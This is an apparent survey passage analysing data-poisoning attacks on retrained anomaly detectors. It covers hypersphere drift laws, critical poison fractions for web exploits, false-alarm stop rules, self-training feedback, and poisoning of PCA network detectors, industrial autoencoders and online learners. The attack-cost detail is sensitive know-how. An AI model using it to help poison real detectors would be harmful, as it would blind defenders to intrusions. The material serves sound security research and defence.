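If the detector keeps all its data, an attacker needs more than six times as many poisoned points to move the boundary three radii. For a move of a tenth of a radius, keeping the data makes almost no difference, because the poison is still a small part of the data and has barely made the center harder to move. Every real exploit that Kloft and Laskov measured lay less than 0.2 radii outside the boundary, so keeping all the data would do little to stop them.

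The drift predicted by the logarithmic law depends heavily on the n clean points at the start. Barreno and colleagues also analysed a detector that starts with none. The first poison point becomes the centre, a shift of one radius, and the next moves the centre by half a radius. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11 is just over 3, an attacker could move this detector three radii with eleven points.

Retraining less often also raises the price. Between two retrainings the boundary stays where it is, so all the poison in that interval has to fit inside the old sphere. Nelson worked out the best way to divide the points over T retrainings when the detector keeps everything: the training set should grow by the same factor each time. To move the centre one radius in two retrainings, the attacker sends n points and then 2n. The first batch moves the centre by half a radius, and so does the second. In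 general the attacker needs at least

n(1 − D/T)^(−T) − n

points. For D = 1 this comes to 3n with two retrainings, 1.87n with ten, and 1.72n in the limit of very many, which is the logarithmic law again. With a single retraining the attacker can never quite reach one radius, however many points they send. For D = 3 the cost is 255n with four retrainings and 34n with ten.

Keeping all the data also makes the detector slow to follow real changes, as Nelson points out. Suppose normal traffic moves to a new average after the detector has stored N points. If it keeps everything, it needs another 19N arrivals to close 95% of the gap. A detector that had run for a year at a steady rate would need nineteen more years. With the fixed window of the linear law, 3n arrivals are enough. Kloft and Laskov therefore regard the logarithmic law as of little practical use, since the purpose of retraining is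 to let the detector adapt.

### Which old point the detector drops

Kloft and Laskov compare four rules for what a detector with a fixed window removes when it adds a new point. It can remove the average, as above, or a random point, which on average gives the same result, D = i/n. It can also remove the oldest point or the point nearest to the new one.

Removing the oldest point is the ordinary sliding window. Kloft and Laskov treat it as similar to removing the average, because in both cases the attacker knows in advance what the detector will remove. The growth is linear in the long run, but a direct calculation shows that it is faster than under the linear law. For the first n arrivals, the detector removes clean points, which lie around D = 0, so each attack point, placed at D + 1, adds (D + 1)/n to D instead of 1/n. The growth therefore compounds, and after i attack points D = (1 +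 1/n)^i − 1, until the clean data has run out. With n = 1,000, the attacker reaches one radius after about 690 points and three radii after about 1,670.

After that the centre moves about two radii per n points, twice the rate of the linear law, because points in a sliding window are on average half a window old. The attacker placed each one a radius ahead of where the centre was at the time, so the centre advances one radius per half window. When the detector removes the average instead, the data is on average a full window old, so the centre advances one radius per window.

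Kloft and Laskov found that an attacker can still shift the centre when each new point replaces the nearest old one. This rule should be a better defence against an attacker who piles points up in one place, because each new point would mostly replace an earlier one and the centre would barely move. But the attacker can choose which point to replace. Each training point has a cell, the region closer to it than to any other training point, and a new point replaces the training point whose cell it lands in. For each cell, the attacker computes the spot inside the sphere that lies furthest ahead of the cell's training point in the attack direction, then uses the spot with the largest gain.

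A simulation tested the attack by sending 500 attack points to a detector with a window of 100 points drawn from a normal distribution, with 2 to 100 features. Displacement grew linearly in every case, at a rate that depended on the number of features. With only a few features, the attack made about as much progress as it would against a detector that keeps every point, where the limit after 500 attack points is ln 6, or 1.8 radii. With many features, displacement exceeded the 5 radii given by the linear law.

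Kloft and Laskov explain the effect with a rough estimate. If n territories of equal size fill a sphere with d dimensions, the radius of each one is n^(−1/d) times the radius of the sphere. For n = 100 this is 10% in two dimensions, 63% in ten and 95% in a hundred. In high dimensions even the nearest old point is therefore far away, so replacing it moves the centre nearly as much as replacing any other. The estimate cannot exceed 100%, so it does not explain why the attack can beat the linear law. That is probably because the attacker can choose to replace a point behind the centre, which gains more than one radius.

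Adding features beyond the number of training points does not help the attacker, because the best attack point is always a combination of the training points and the direction to the target. If the sphere moves entirely clear of an old point's territory, the attacker can no longer replace that point. It then stays in the window permanently and holds the centre back, so the attacker has to replace such points before this happens, even when another replacement would give a larger step.

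### Mixing in clean data

An attacker rarely supplies every new training point. Suppose each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν and is otherwise clean, and that the mean of the clean points is the starting centre. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, solved this case for the detector that removes the average.

1. If the new point is adversarial, it lies one radius ahead of the centre, and D grows by 1/n.
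2. If it is clean, it lies on average at 0, which is D radii behind the centre, and D shrinks by D/n on average.
3. The expected change per arrival is therefore [ν − (1 − ν)D]/n.

The attacker's push is the same size at every step, since the best poison is always exactly one radius ahead. The pull of the clean data grows with the displacement. The two balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, which gives

D = ν/(1 − ν).

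This is the poisoning odds. Below the balance point, the remaining distance to it shrinks by the factor 1 − (1 − ν)/n with each arrival. Starting from D = 0, the expected displacement after i arrivals is

D = (1 − c_i) · ν/(1 − ν), with c_i = (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i.

Here c_i is the fraction of the distance the attacker has yet to cover. It starts at 1 and tends to zero, so drift levels off for any ν below 1. As ν approaches 1, the formula approaches the linear law D = i/n.

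An attacker who controls 10% of the training data can thus expect to move the centre by at most 0.111 radii, however long the attack lasts. The limit is 0.1 if the admission rule stays fixed at the original sphere, and a static attacker who places all the poison on the original boundary also ends at 0.1, so adapting to the moving boundary adds only a ninth. For an attacker with half of the data, adapting doubles the drift from 0.5 to 1. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) computes certificates against adaptive attackers for a wider range of learners, but it assumes a fixed set of allowed poison points, whereas here the allowed set moves with the centre.

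The window length n appears only in c_i. It changes how long the attacker takes but not where the drift ends. For ν = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the attacker covers 95% of the distance in about 3,300 arrivals, of which 330 are poison. With n = 10,000 it takes about 33,000 arrivals, and the limit is still 0.111.

Other rules for old data give the same limit at a different speed:

| Rule for old data (ν = 0.1, n = 1,000) | Arrivals to reach 95% of the limit | Limit of D |
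|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, remove the oldest | about 1,040 | 0.111 |
| Fixed window, remove an average point | about 3,330 | 0.111 |
| Keep every point | about 26,900 | 0.111 |

The limit is the same because, once the drift has settled, the centre must equal the average of the points the detector admits, which are clean points at 0 and poison at D + 1. So D = ν(D + 1), whatever the detector does with old data. The sliding window gets there fastest because it has dropped all of its original clean points after n arrivals. If the detector removes an average point instead, the original points lose influence gradually, and about 5% of their weight is left after 3n arrivals. For a detector that keeps all its data, the logarithmic law now only delays the attacker.

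These are all expected values. In a real run the centre wanders around them, which helps an attacker who needs the detector to accept a target only once. Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance implies a long-run standard deviation of at most 0.025 radii when ν = 0.1 and n = 1,000, which is nearly a quarter of the limit. With n = 100,000 the bound is 0.0025 radii. A longer window therefore helps a little, because the centre is less likely to drift past the limit by chance. In a simulation with n = 100,000, ν = 0.05 and clean points spread evenly over a disc or circle, the displacement stayed very close to the predicted curve for all 500,000 arrivals.

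The derivation also assumes that the detector admits every clean point, however far the centre has moved, which Kloft and Laskov call "somewhat unrealistic". Once the sphere has shifted, some clean points can fall outside it on the far side, and these would move the centre back the most. If the detector rejects them, the drift can exceed ν/(1 − ν) unless the operator limits the false-alarm rate.

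### The critical fraction

Solving D = ν/(1 − ν) for ν gives

critical fraction = D/(1 + D).

The attacker needs 9.1% of the data to move the centre 0.1 radii, 20% to move it 0.25 radii, 50% to move it one radius, and 75% to move it three radii. These shares follow the same formula as Kearns and Li's limit, ε/(1 + ε), with the distance in radii in place of ε, because both results set a minimum for the ratio of poisoned to clean data.

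In the long run an attacker below the critical fraction gains nothing by being patient, chance excursions aside. One who is exactly at it approaches the target without quite arriving. Above it, the time needed falls quickly. Take a target that requires D = 0.179, for which the critical fraction is 15.2%, and a detector that removes an average point:

| Adversarial fraction | Limit of D | Arrivals needed | Poison points needed |
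|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.163 | never | – |
| 16% | 0.190 | 3.3n | 0.53n |
| 20% | 0.250 | 1.6n | 0.31n |
| 30% | 0.429 | 0.77n | 0.23n |
| 100% | none | 0.18n | 0.18n |

An attacker who sends poison slowly to avoid notice has to send more of it in total, because the clean data undoes part of its effect in the meantime. At 16%, the attacker needs about three times as many poison points as at 100%.

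### Retraining in batches

Many operators retrain once a week or once a month and replace all of the training data each time. If the attacker supplies a share ν of every batch, the first retraining moves the centre by ν. The sphere has then moved too, so the attacker can place the next batch at 1 + ν, and the second retraining puts the centre at ν(1 + ν). In general the new displacement is ν times one plus the old one, and after k rounds

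D = ν + ν² + … + ν^k = ν(1 − ν^k)/(1 − ν).

| Adversarial fraction | After 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 30% | 0.300 | 0.390 | 0.417 | 0.428 | 0.429 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.969 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.800 | 1.440 | 1.952 | 2.689 | 4 |

Total drift approaches a limit of 1/(1 − ν) times the first shift, where ν is the attacker's share of the training data. An attacker with 10% of the data causes 90% of the possible drift in the first retraining and practically all of it within three. Repeated retraining helps an attacker with most of the data much more, and at 80% the limit is five times the first shift.

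This detector keeps neither old data nor old parameters, so the shift carries over only because the old centre determines which points can enter the next batch.

If each retraining replaces a share f of the data, removing old points at random, the expected displacement D changes by f[ν − (1 − ν)D]. This formula covers both full replacement, where f = 1, and the continuous stream, where each retraining replaces one point in n and f = 1/n. The limit is ν/(1 − ν) for any f, and f affects only how many retrainings it takes to get close.

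### Experiments on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these laws on real web requests. They recorded 145,069 requests, averaging 489 bytes, over ten days at Fraunhofer FIRST, a research institute in Germany, and drew 2,950 of them at random as their normal data. For the malicious data, they generated 69 attacks in a virtual network using 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing security by breaking into systems. They then changed incidental details of the attacks to match the normal traffic, for example by replacing the web addresses with those of the real server.

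Their detector describes a request by how often each of the 256³ (about 16.8 million) possible three-byte sequences occurs in it. It scales each list of counts to length 1 so that long requests do not look abnormal just because they are long. Normal requests effectively vary in far fewer dimensions, with 250 directions accounting for 99% of the variation in samples of 1,000 requests. That is still enough dimensions for an attack to work well against a detector that drops the nearest point.

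The attacker has to send a real request, not a point in this space, and finding the sequence of bytes that best matches a given list of counts is computationally hard. Kloft and Laskov avoided this problem by joining pieces of normal requests in roughly the right proportions. The server will ignore the result if the attacker puts it in a made-up header or in the body of a type of request that does not need one. The main drawback is length, since very long requests are conspicuous.

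Kloft and Laskov first let the attacker supply all new data, and had the detector drop the nearest old point. The window held 250 requests, and the radius allowed one false alarm per thousand. The attacks succeeded for all 20 exploits after replacing 2% to 35% of the window, or roughly 5 to 90 requests. Displacement again grew linearly, but at about half the rate given by the linear law. They attribute the difference to the approximations needed to turn points into valid requests.

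They computed critical fractions for an attacker who controls only part of the traffic. They trained the detector on 1,000 normal requests, again with one false alarm per thousand, measured how far outside the boundary each exploit lay, and put the median distance for each class into the formula. They repeated this ten times. The table lists nine of the 20 classes.

| Exploit | Distance outside the boundary (radii) | Critical fraction |
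|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| AWStats ConfigDir execution | 0.067 | 6.3% |
| Barracuda image execution | 0.073 | 6.8% |
| PHP include | 0.097 | 8.8% |
| Pajax execute | 0.107 | 9.7% |
| eDirectory host | 0.153 | 13.2% |
| IIS 5.0 IDQ | 0.162 | 14.0% |
| Apache chunked encoding | 0.176 | 15.0% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% |

The other eleven all lie between 13.3% and 15.1%. They probably cluster at the top because of how the detector represents requests. Every request vector has length 1 and no count can be negative, so even a request that has nothing in common with normal traffic can be only a limited distance from the centre. If that limit is about 1.18 radii, no exploit could have a critical fraction much above 15%, however unusual it was.

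They then simulated attacks on the detector that removes an average point. For the WebDAV exploit, which is the furthest from the boundary, the formula predicts that an attacker needs 15.2% of the traffic. The attack failed at 5%, 10% and 14%, and succeeded at 16%. For the ALT-N exploit, which is the closest, the formula predicts 5.5%. The attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. The predictions were right to within about a percentage point for both exploits, but the simulations used only one site's traffic and an attacker who behaves exactly as the theory assumes.

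Kloft and Laskov argue that needing so much traffic could be a serious obstacle on highly visible sites, but how serious depends on the site's size. Their own server at Fraunhofer received about 14,500 requests a day. An attacker would have to add about 2,600 a day, little more than a megabyte of data, to supply 15.2% of the total, and 850 a day would be enough for the easiest exploit. On a site with 100 million requests a day, the same attacker would have to send about 18 million. The duration is not much of an obstacle on a small site either. An attacker supplying 10% of the Fraunhofer server's traffic would come within 5% of the limit in about five hours with a window of 1,000 requests, and in about three weeks with a window of 100,000.

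## When the current model decides what it learns from

The limit of ν/(1 − ν) radii assumes that the detector never rejects a clean point. A real detector tests clean data and poison the same way, so once its sphere has shifted, it rejects clean points on the side it moved away from while still accepting the attacker's points. Each shift therefore leaves fewer clean points to counter the next one.

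### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the clean points are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the detector accepts any point within distance 1 of its centre. The centre starts at 0, so the detector initially accepts every clean point. Suppose the attacker then moves the centre to a point D between 0 and 2.

1. The detector now admits clean points only from D − 1 to 1, which is a share 1 − D/2 of them.
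2. The average of these points is D/2, so an admitted clean point lies on average D/2 behind the centre.
3. The average pull of a clean arrival is therefore (D/2)(1 − D/2). It would be D if the detector admitted everything.
4. A poison arrival always gets in and pushes the centre forward with strength 1.

The push and the pull balance when

(D/2)(1 − D/2) = ν/(1 − ν).

At ν = 0.1 this gives D = 0.255, more than twice the 0.111 the attacker reaches when the detector accepts every clean point. The detector rejects only 12.7% of the clean points at this stage, but those points would have supplied 56% of the pull back toward the clean mean.

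The left-hand side is at most 1/4, which it reaches at D = 1. If the poisoning odds are above 1/4, which means ν is above 20%, the pull is always weaker than the push and the centre never settles.

| Adversarial fraction ν | Limit of D, all clean points admitted | Limit of D, outlying clean points rejected | Clean points rejected at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.020 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.111 | 5.6% |
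| 10% | 0.111 | 0.255 | 12.7% |
| 15% | 0.176 | 0.458 | 22.9% |
| 20% | 0.250 | 1 | 50% |
| 21% | 0.266 | none | all, in the end |

When the adversary's share is just above 20%, the runaway is slow because the push barely exceeds the pull around D = 1. If the detector removes an average point at each update, the centre needs about 53n arrivals to move two radii at a 21% share, 19n at 25% and 12n at 30%, where n is the window length.

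The equation has a second solution, D = 1.745 at ν = 0.1. If the centre is between the two solutions, it drifts back toward the first, but once past the second it keeps moving outward. An attacker who pushes the centre past 1.745 radii by briefly supplying most of the traffic can then return to 10% of it, and the drift will continue. Beyond two radii the detector rejects all clean data, so the centre does not return even if the attacker leaves.

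The feedback also changes how much repeated retraining matters. The next table shows this for an operator who replaces all the training data each time, so only the position of the old boundary carries over.

| Retraining | ν = 10%, all clean points admitted | ν = 10%, outliers rejected | ν = 25%, all clean points admitted | ν = 25%, outliers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
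| 2 | 0.110 | 0.160 | 0.313 | 0.435 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.196 | 0.328 | 0.581 |
| 5 | 0.111 | 0.232 | 0.333 | 0.811 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.253 | 0.333 | 1.350 |

With 10% poison, the first retraining now accounts for 39% of the eventual drift instead of 90%. With 25%, the centre drifts past two radii at the thirteenth retraining. It then moves a full radius at each retraining, because the detector is learning only from poison.

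The 20% threshold is specific to this example, where clean points reach right up to the boundary. If the radius is r times the distance to the furthest clean point, with r between 1 and 2, the same calculation gives a threshold at a poison-to-clean ratio of r/4. Setting r = 1.5 raises the threshold from 20% to 27% of the data. A wider sphere lets in some attacks from the start, but widening it slightly can do almost no harm. With 10% poison and r = 1.125, the detector never rejects a clean point, and the boundary on the attacker's side ends up at 1.25, compared with 1.255 for r = 1.

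### Stopping when false alarms rise

A detector that has drifted this far raises many false alarms. At 10% poison, the one in the example flags about one clean input in eight, which an operator would probably notice. Kloft and Laskov based a defence on the false-alarm rate. The detector learns only while that rate stays at or below a limit α. If the rate exceeds α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state, and the attacker has to start again. In the preprint, they also switch learning off for a time.

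They proved that under this rule the expected displacement satisfies

D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

Dividing top and bottom by 1 − ν gives a simpler form, (odds + α)/(1 − α), and a short argument shows where it comes from:

1. Clean points average 0 overall. The rejected ones are at most a share α of them, and none lies more than one radius from the original centre.
2. The rejected points can therefore contribute at most −α to that average, so the admitted ones contribute at most +α.
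3. At least a share 1 − α of the clean points still get in, and each pulls the centre back by its distance from it. The average pull is at least (1 − α)D − α.
4. The push from the poison is 1, as before. The two balance at (1 − α)D − α = odds, and solving for D gives the bound.

In the one-dimensional example, the false-alarm rate settles at 12.7% when ν = 0.1. With α = 0.127 the bound is 0.273, just above the actual displacement of 0.255. The bound is higher because the proof allows for rejected points lying a full radius from the original centre on average, while in this example they average 0.87 radii.

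For small α the bound is close to the old limit:

| Adversarial fraction ν | α = 0 | α = 0.1% | α = 0.5% | α = 1% | α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.108 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.117 | 0.122 | 0.170 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.251 | 0.256 | 0.263 | 0.316 |
| 30% | 0.429 | 0.430 | 0.436 | 0.443 | 0.504 |

The stop therefore prevents the runaway, but it does not lower the guaranteed limit below ν/(1 − ν). Without rejections, the bound on the variance shrinks to zero as the window grows. With rejections, at α = 0.5% and ν = 0.1, the bound still allows a standard deviation of 0.036 radii for the longest window, nearly a third of the limit. The proof also assumes that the clean data are symmetric along the attack direction, so that returning to the safe state does not itself help the attacker.

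The inequality in the formal statement of the rule is reversed in both the preprint and the 2012 journal article. As written, the detector would learn only while at least a share α of clean points fell outside the sphere. The surrounding prose and the proof use the intended condition, so the theorem is unaffected.

### The test at 0.5%

To choose a practical value of α, Kloft and Laskov reused their recorded web requests. They set the radius so that the detector flagged about 0.1% of normal requests at the start. Then they ran streams that mixed normal requests with poison aimed at the WebDAV exploit, the hardest of their targets, and tracked the false-alarm rate on 500 requests held out from training. From the highest rates in ten runs of 10,000 steps, they concluded that a limit of 0.5% would not disrupt normal operation.

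At that limit, the share of traffic at which the bound proves that an attacker cannot reach the WebDAV target falls from 15.2% to 14.8%. For the easiest exploit, it falls from 5.5% to 5.0%. The simulated attacks on the two exploits are also consistent with these lower figures.

The sample of 500 is small for this purpose, because 0.5% of it is only 2.5 requests. If the true rate is 0.1%, about one such sample in 70 would contain three or more false alarms by chance. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until the operator can estimate the rate with confidence. On their own site, a day's requests would produce about 15 false alarms at 0.1% and 73 at 0.5%, a difference that is easy to detect.

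Moving the centre causes far fewer false alarms in real traffic than in the one-dimensional example, where a displacement of only 0.01 radii already produces 0.5%. This is probably because normal requests vary in hundreds of directions, and most of that variation is at right angles to any one attack. If the centre moves 0.18 radii at right angles to the line joining it to some request, the request falls outside the sphere only if it was already within 1.6% of the edge. The detector therefore keeps most of its clean data, and the feedback is weak. But this also makes the false-alarm rate a poor sign of drift, because an attacker can move the centre far enough to hide an exploit while the rate barely changes.

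### What the stop costs

Kloft and Laskov warn that setting the limit on the false-alarm rate too low would shut down learning almost permanently, while setting it too high would fail to stop an attack. Legitimate changes in traffic also raise the false-alarm rate, so learning can stop just when the detector most needs to retrain. If the detector then stays the same while traffic keeps changing, the rate rises further and learning remains off.

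An attacker may want this outcome and can cause it deliberately. How easily depends on how the operator measures false alarms. It is easiest when the operator counts all flagged inputs without checking which were harmless. On a site with 14,500 requests a day, a normal rate of 0.1% and a limit of 0.5%, about 60 junk requests a day would then be enough. Moving the centre far enough to hide the WebDAV exploit would take about 2,600. Kloft and Laskov mention attacks that send junk to cause false alarms but do not analyse them.

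Measuring the rate on a fixed set of vetted clean inputs removes this weakness, because the attacker cannot add junk to the set. The attacker then has to move the boundary itself. In the one-dimensional example this still takes few poison points, since the stop takes effect at a displacement of 2α. With a limit of 0.5% and a window of 1,000 points, ten poison points on the boundary are enough to reach that displacement, and an attacker who supplies about 0.5% of the stream can keep the detector at the limit. On traffic like Kloft and Laskov's, the attacker would need many more poison points, for the geometric reason above. The vetted set also goes out of date, and a detector that has correctly followed a change in traffic may then flag much of the set.

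Analysts can instead inspect flagged inputs by hand, which is accurate but lets the attacker use up their time. Whichever method the operator chooses, the stop replaces a risk of missed attacks with a risk that the model goes stale. That works well for a detector whose normal traffic changes slowly, but poorly for a spam filter.

### Models that label their own training data

Some systems admit every input but use the current model to label it, a method called self-training or pseudo-labelling. These systems discard no clean points, but they give the wrong label to points on the wrong side of a shifted boundary, and training on those labels helps to keep the boundary where it is.

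Suppose inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, with harmless messages below 0 and spam above. At each retraining, the operator discards all old data and places the boundary halfway between the average harmless message and the average spam message. The attacker supplies 10% of each batch and puts every poison point just on the harmless side of the current boundary, so the filter labels it harmless.

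If someone else labels the clean messages correctly, the boundary settles at ν/2, or 0.05, and the filter misses 5% of spam. If the previous model labels them, the boundary settles at the positive solution t of

t² + (1 + odds)t = odds,

which is 0.092 for 10% poison. The filter now misses 9.2% of spam, nearly twice as much. With 50% poison the two figures are 25% and 41%. Training only on inputs that the model labels with confidence helps a little in this example. If the operator discards the half of the inputs nearest the boundary, the limit falls from 0.092 to 0.080.

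When the model labels its own training data, the shift also persists after the attack ends, even though the operator has kept neither old data nor old parameters. Each clean batch only halves the remaining shift, whereas with correct labels the first clean batch puts the boundary back at 0. Unlike the sphere's shift, this filter's shift stays bounded, because clean data from both classes keeps coming in. SpamAssassin's automatic mode avoids this feedback by ignoring the learned part of the score when it labels mail.

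An operator can also let several models vote on what to admit. Kloft and Laskov discuss a 2009 method by Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues, which trains many small models on different parts of the data and uses the older ones to clean the data for the newest. They point out that an attacker who knows the small models can craft points that all of them accept, and so poison the next one. Voting narrows the range of poisoned points that can get in, but the training data still depends on past models.

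### Gradual poisoning of network detectors

The best-known experiments on poisoning over several retrainings, from 2008 and 2009, tested detectors that monitor traffic volume on a network's main links. These detectors use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which data varies most. If normal traffic varies mostly along four directions, the detector can flag any measurement with a large component outside them. The attacker tries to hide a later flood of traffic, meant to overwhelm a target, by making the flood's direction look like normal variation.

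Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested this on data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 main sites. The data had a measurement every five minutes for each of 54 links. The attacker controlled one site and added traffic along one route for a week, and the detector trained on that week's data. One version added a fixed amount at random moments. A more effective version added more when the site was already busier than average, which made the busy periods stand out further.

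On clean data the detector missed 4% of floods. Adding an average of 4% more traffic to the links along the route doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. Giving the detector more principal components did not help.

The team also tested a slower attack, called Boiling Frog, in which the attacker raised the extra traffic a little each week. With rises of 5% a week over three weeks, the chance of hiding a flood reached 50%. Those rises add up to about 16%, so the result can't be compared directly with the 24% chance from a single week at 10%. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* reports that slow attacks need much less extra traffic and take only moderately longer. A slow rise helps the attacker if each week's model is used to screen the next week's data, because each increase is then checked only against a model already trained on the previous one.

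These percentages are not adversarial fractions in the sense of ν, because the attacker slightly changed the values of existing measurements, perhaps half of them or more, instead of adding data points to clean ones. The bounds for the sphere therefore do not cover this attack. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein and colleagues followed these attacks with a defence for the same type of detector.

### Detectors for industrial plants

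Later experiments on industrial control systems gave more mixed results. The detectors were autoencoders, neural networks that compress sensor readings and then try to reconstruct them. A badly reconstructed reading sets off an alert. The attacker controls a sensor and sends false values from it, for example to make a full water tank look empty so that it overflows.

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) assumed that the operator regularly retrains the detector on new readings that caused no alert, so the current model's alerts determine what the next model is trained on. The attacker works towards the final false value in steps, each small enough to cause no alert. The attack counts as a failure if the poisoned model raises any false alarm on the validation data.

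On artificial wave-shaped signals running from −1 to 1, the attacker could hide a false value up to 0.4 away from the true one, but that took more poison than there was training data. Kravchik and Shabtai then tested ten recorded attacks involving false sensor values from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. None could be hidden at full size. When scaled down, four got through, one of which needed no poison. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of the four, and lowering the alert threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped the last.

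A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) got a different result in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. They simulated seven of the SWaT attacks by making the same changes to normal recordings. When the network took two consecutive readings as input, poisoning worked for all seven attacks, with between one and eleven poison sequences for each. When it took 30 readings, poisoning worked for six, with between five and 39 sequences.

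Neither paper isolates the reason for the change. In the 2020 paper, most of the recorded attacks pushed a sensor far beyond anything in the training data, in one case to 1.8 when the normal maximum was 1.0. The simulated attacks changed a reading by no more than the width of its normal range. The 2021 team also started each retraining from the original trained model instead of from scratch, which may have made the model easier to move.

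The successful attacks in 2021 required a lot of poisoned data. In one test on artificial signals, the attacker needed 12 poison sequences against clean training data equivalent to ten, or 55% of the total, to hide a large false value near the bottom of the wave. At the top of the wave, where a false value goes beyond the normal range, hiding one less than half that size took 123 sequences. Kravchik and colleagues found that with unlimited time they could make the model accept almost any target, except values the network's last layer could not output. This fits the theory for the sphere, because the attacker's share of the data grew with every step in these experiments. An attacker limited to a fixed 10% of the data would also face a steady supply of clean readings.

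The team tested several ways to make poisoning harder. A lower alert threshold forced the attacker to take smaller steps, and on SWaT the threshold could drop to 0.05 without false alarms. Longer sequences also required more poison sequences, but lowered the overall detection score by 2 to 4%. Running two detectors side by side, one on sequences of two readings and one on sequences of 22, worked best on the artificial signals. To hide a false value 0.5 away from the true one, the attacker needed eight poison sequences against the first detector alone, five against the second alone and 62 against both together.

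All of these experiments used recorded or artificial signals, which do not react to the attacker. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, a later paper on the same two attack methods, added a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. It found that systems under active control are difficult to poison. A likely reason is that the plant's controller responds to each false reading by changing valves and flows, so the readings from other sensors soon stop matching the false ones.

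## Models updated from their previous parameters

Many operators never refit a model from scratch, either because adjusting the existing parameters takes less computation or because they no longer have the old data. The effect of old poison then persists in the parameters. A model with a single parameter shows how far this effect can build up.

### One step towards each new task

Suppose the model is a single number, w, and the data arrives in batches called tasks. Each task has an optimum, the value of w that fits its data best. After each task, the operator moves w a fraction γ of the way to that optimum:

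new w = (1 − γ) × old w + γ × optimum.

Every clean task has its optimum at 0. The attacker poisons each task with probability ν, which moves that task's optimum to s. The displacement D is the average of w.

1. The step keeps (1 − γ)D of the old displacement.
2. The new optimum averages νs, so the step adds γνs.
3. D stops changing when D = (1 − γ)D + γνs, which gives D = νs.

A smaller step size reduces the damage from each poisoned task and the correction from each clean task by the same factor, so the step size cancels out.

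What γ does set is how fast the model gets there and how much it fluctuates. After i tasks the average displacement is νs(1 − (1 − γ)^i). The variance V settles where V = (1 − γ)²V + γ²ν(1 − ν)s², so the standard deviation is s√(γν(1 − ν)/(2 − γ)). For ν = 0.1 and s = 1:

| Step γ | Average displacement | Standard deviation | Tasks to reach 95% of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.300 | 1 |
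| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.173 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.069 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.021 | 299 |

With γ = 1, the model keeps nothing from its previous parameters and is exactly at the attacker's target after one task in ten. With γ = 0.01, it mostly stays between 0.06 and 0.14. An attacker who needs to succeed only once would therefore prefer a model updated with γ = 1.

If the attack stops, each clean task removes a fraction γ of the remaining shift. This halves the shift after about seven tasks with γ = 0.1 and after 69 with γ = 0.01. The previous parameters therefore work like a training window about 1/γ tasks long, in which old data fades gradually. The version of Kloft and Laskov's detector that removes an average point makes the same update, with γ = 1/n. Its limit was ν/(1 − ν) instead of ν because its admission rule moved with the centre, whereas inherited parameters alone carry a shift forward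 without adding to it.

This depends on the clean data having a single optimum. Suppose instead that the clean loss is (w² − 1)²/4, which has two equally good minima, at −1 and 1, with a hump between them. The model starts at −1, and each poison point pushes it to the right with strength 1. Clean data pushes back with a strength of at most 0.385, so with small steps the model crosses the hump only if the ratio of poisoned to clean points exceeds 0.385, a poisoned share of about 28%. After it crosses, clean data pulls it to 1 and keeps it there permanently. Neural networks can have many such minima, so the fading in the simple model may not carry over to them.

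### Why order and observation help an attacker

In the simple model, if chance decides which tasks an attacker controls, observing w doesn't help them, because each poisoned task adds γs to w regardless of its current value. An adaptive attacker can do better than a static one only if they can choose when to poison, or if a point's effect depends on the current w.

The timing of the poison can matter a great deal. If γ = 0.1 and the attacker can poison 10 of 100 tasks, spreading the poison evenly keeps the model around 0.1, while poisoning the last ten tasks moves the final model to 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65. The attacker's share of the whole stream does little to limit their influence when the model depends mostly on the last ten tasks or so.

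Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied how the timing of poisoned examples affects an attack. The learner was a logistic regression model that took one small step for each example in a stream of 400, and the attacker could change a limited number of examples. They compared attacks that used the order of the stream with an older attack that was designed for a fixed dataset, inserting its poisoned examples at random positions. The order-aware attacks did more damage on two image datasets and a spam dataset, but not much more on a synthetic one. When only the final classifier mattered and the step size was constant or fell slowly, the best attacks changed examples near the end of the stream. When the classifier was in use throughout, they mostly changed examples near the start.

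Learners whose step size fell quickly were the most vulnerable, and attacks on them concentrated on the start of the stream in both settings. A rough calculation shows why. With the step size and penalty used for the image data, the penalty shrinks the old parameters by a fraction 0.1/t at step t. Ignoring the curvature of the loss, an example's weight in the final classifier then falls roughly as t^(−0.9), and the first 40 examples carry nearly 60% of the weight of all 400. Wang and Chaudhuri recommended methods in which no classifier depends heavily on a few examples, such as averaging the classifiers from the second half of the stream, but did not test this.

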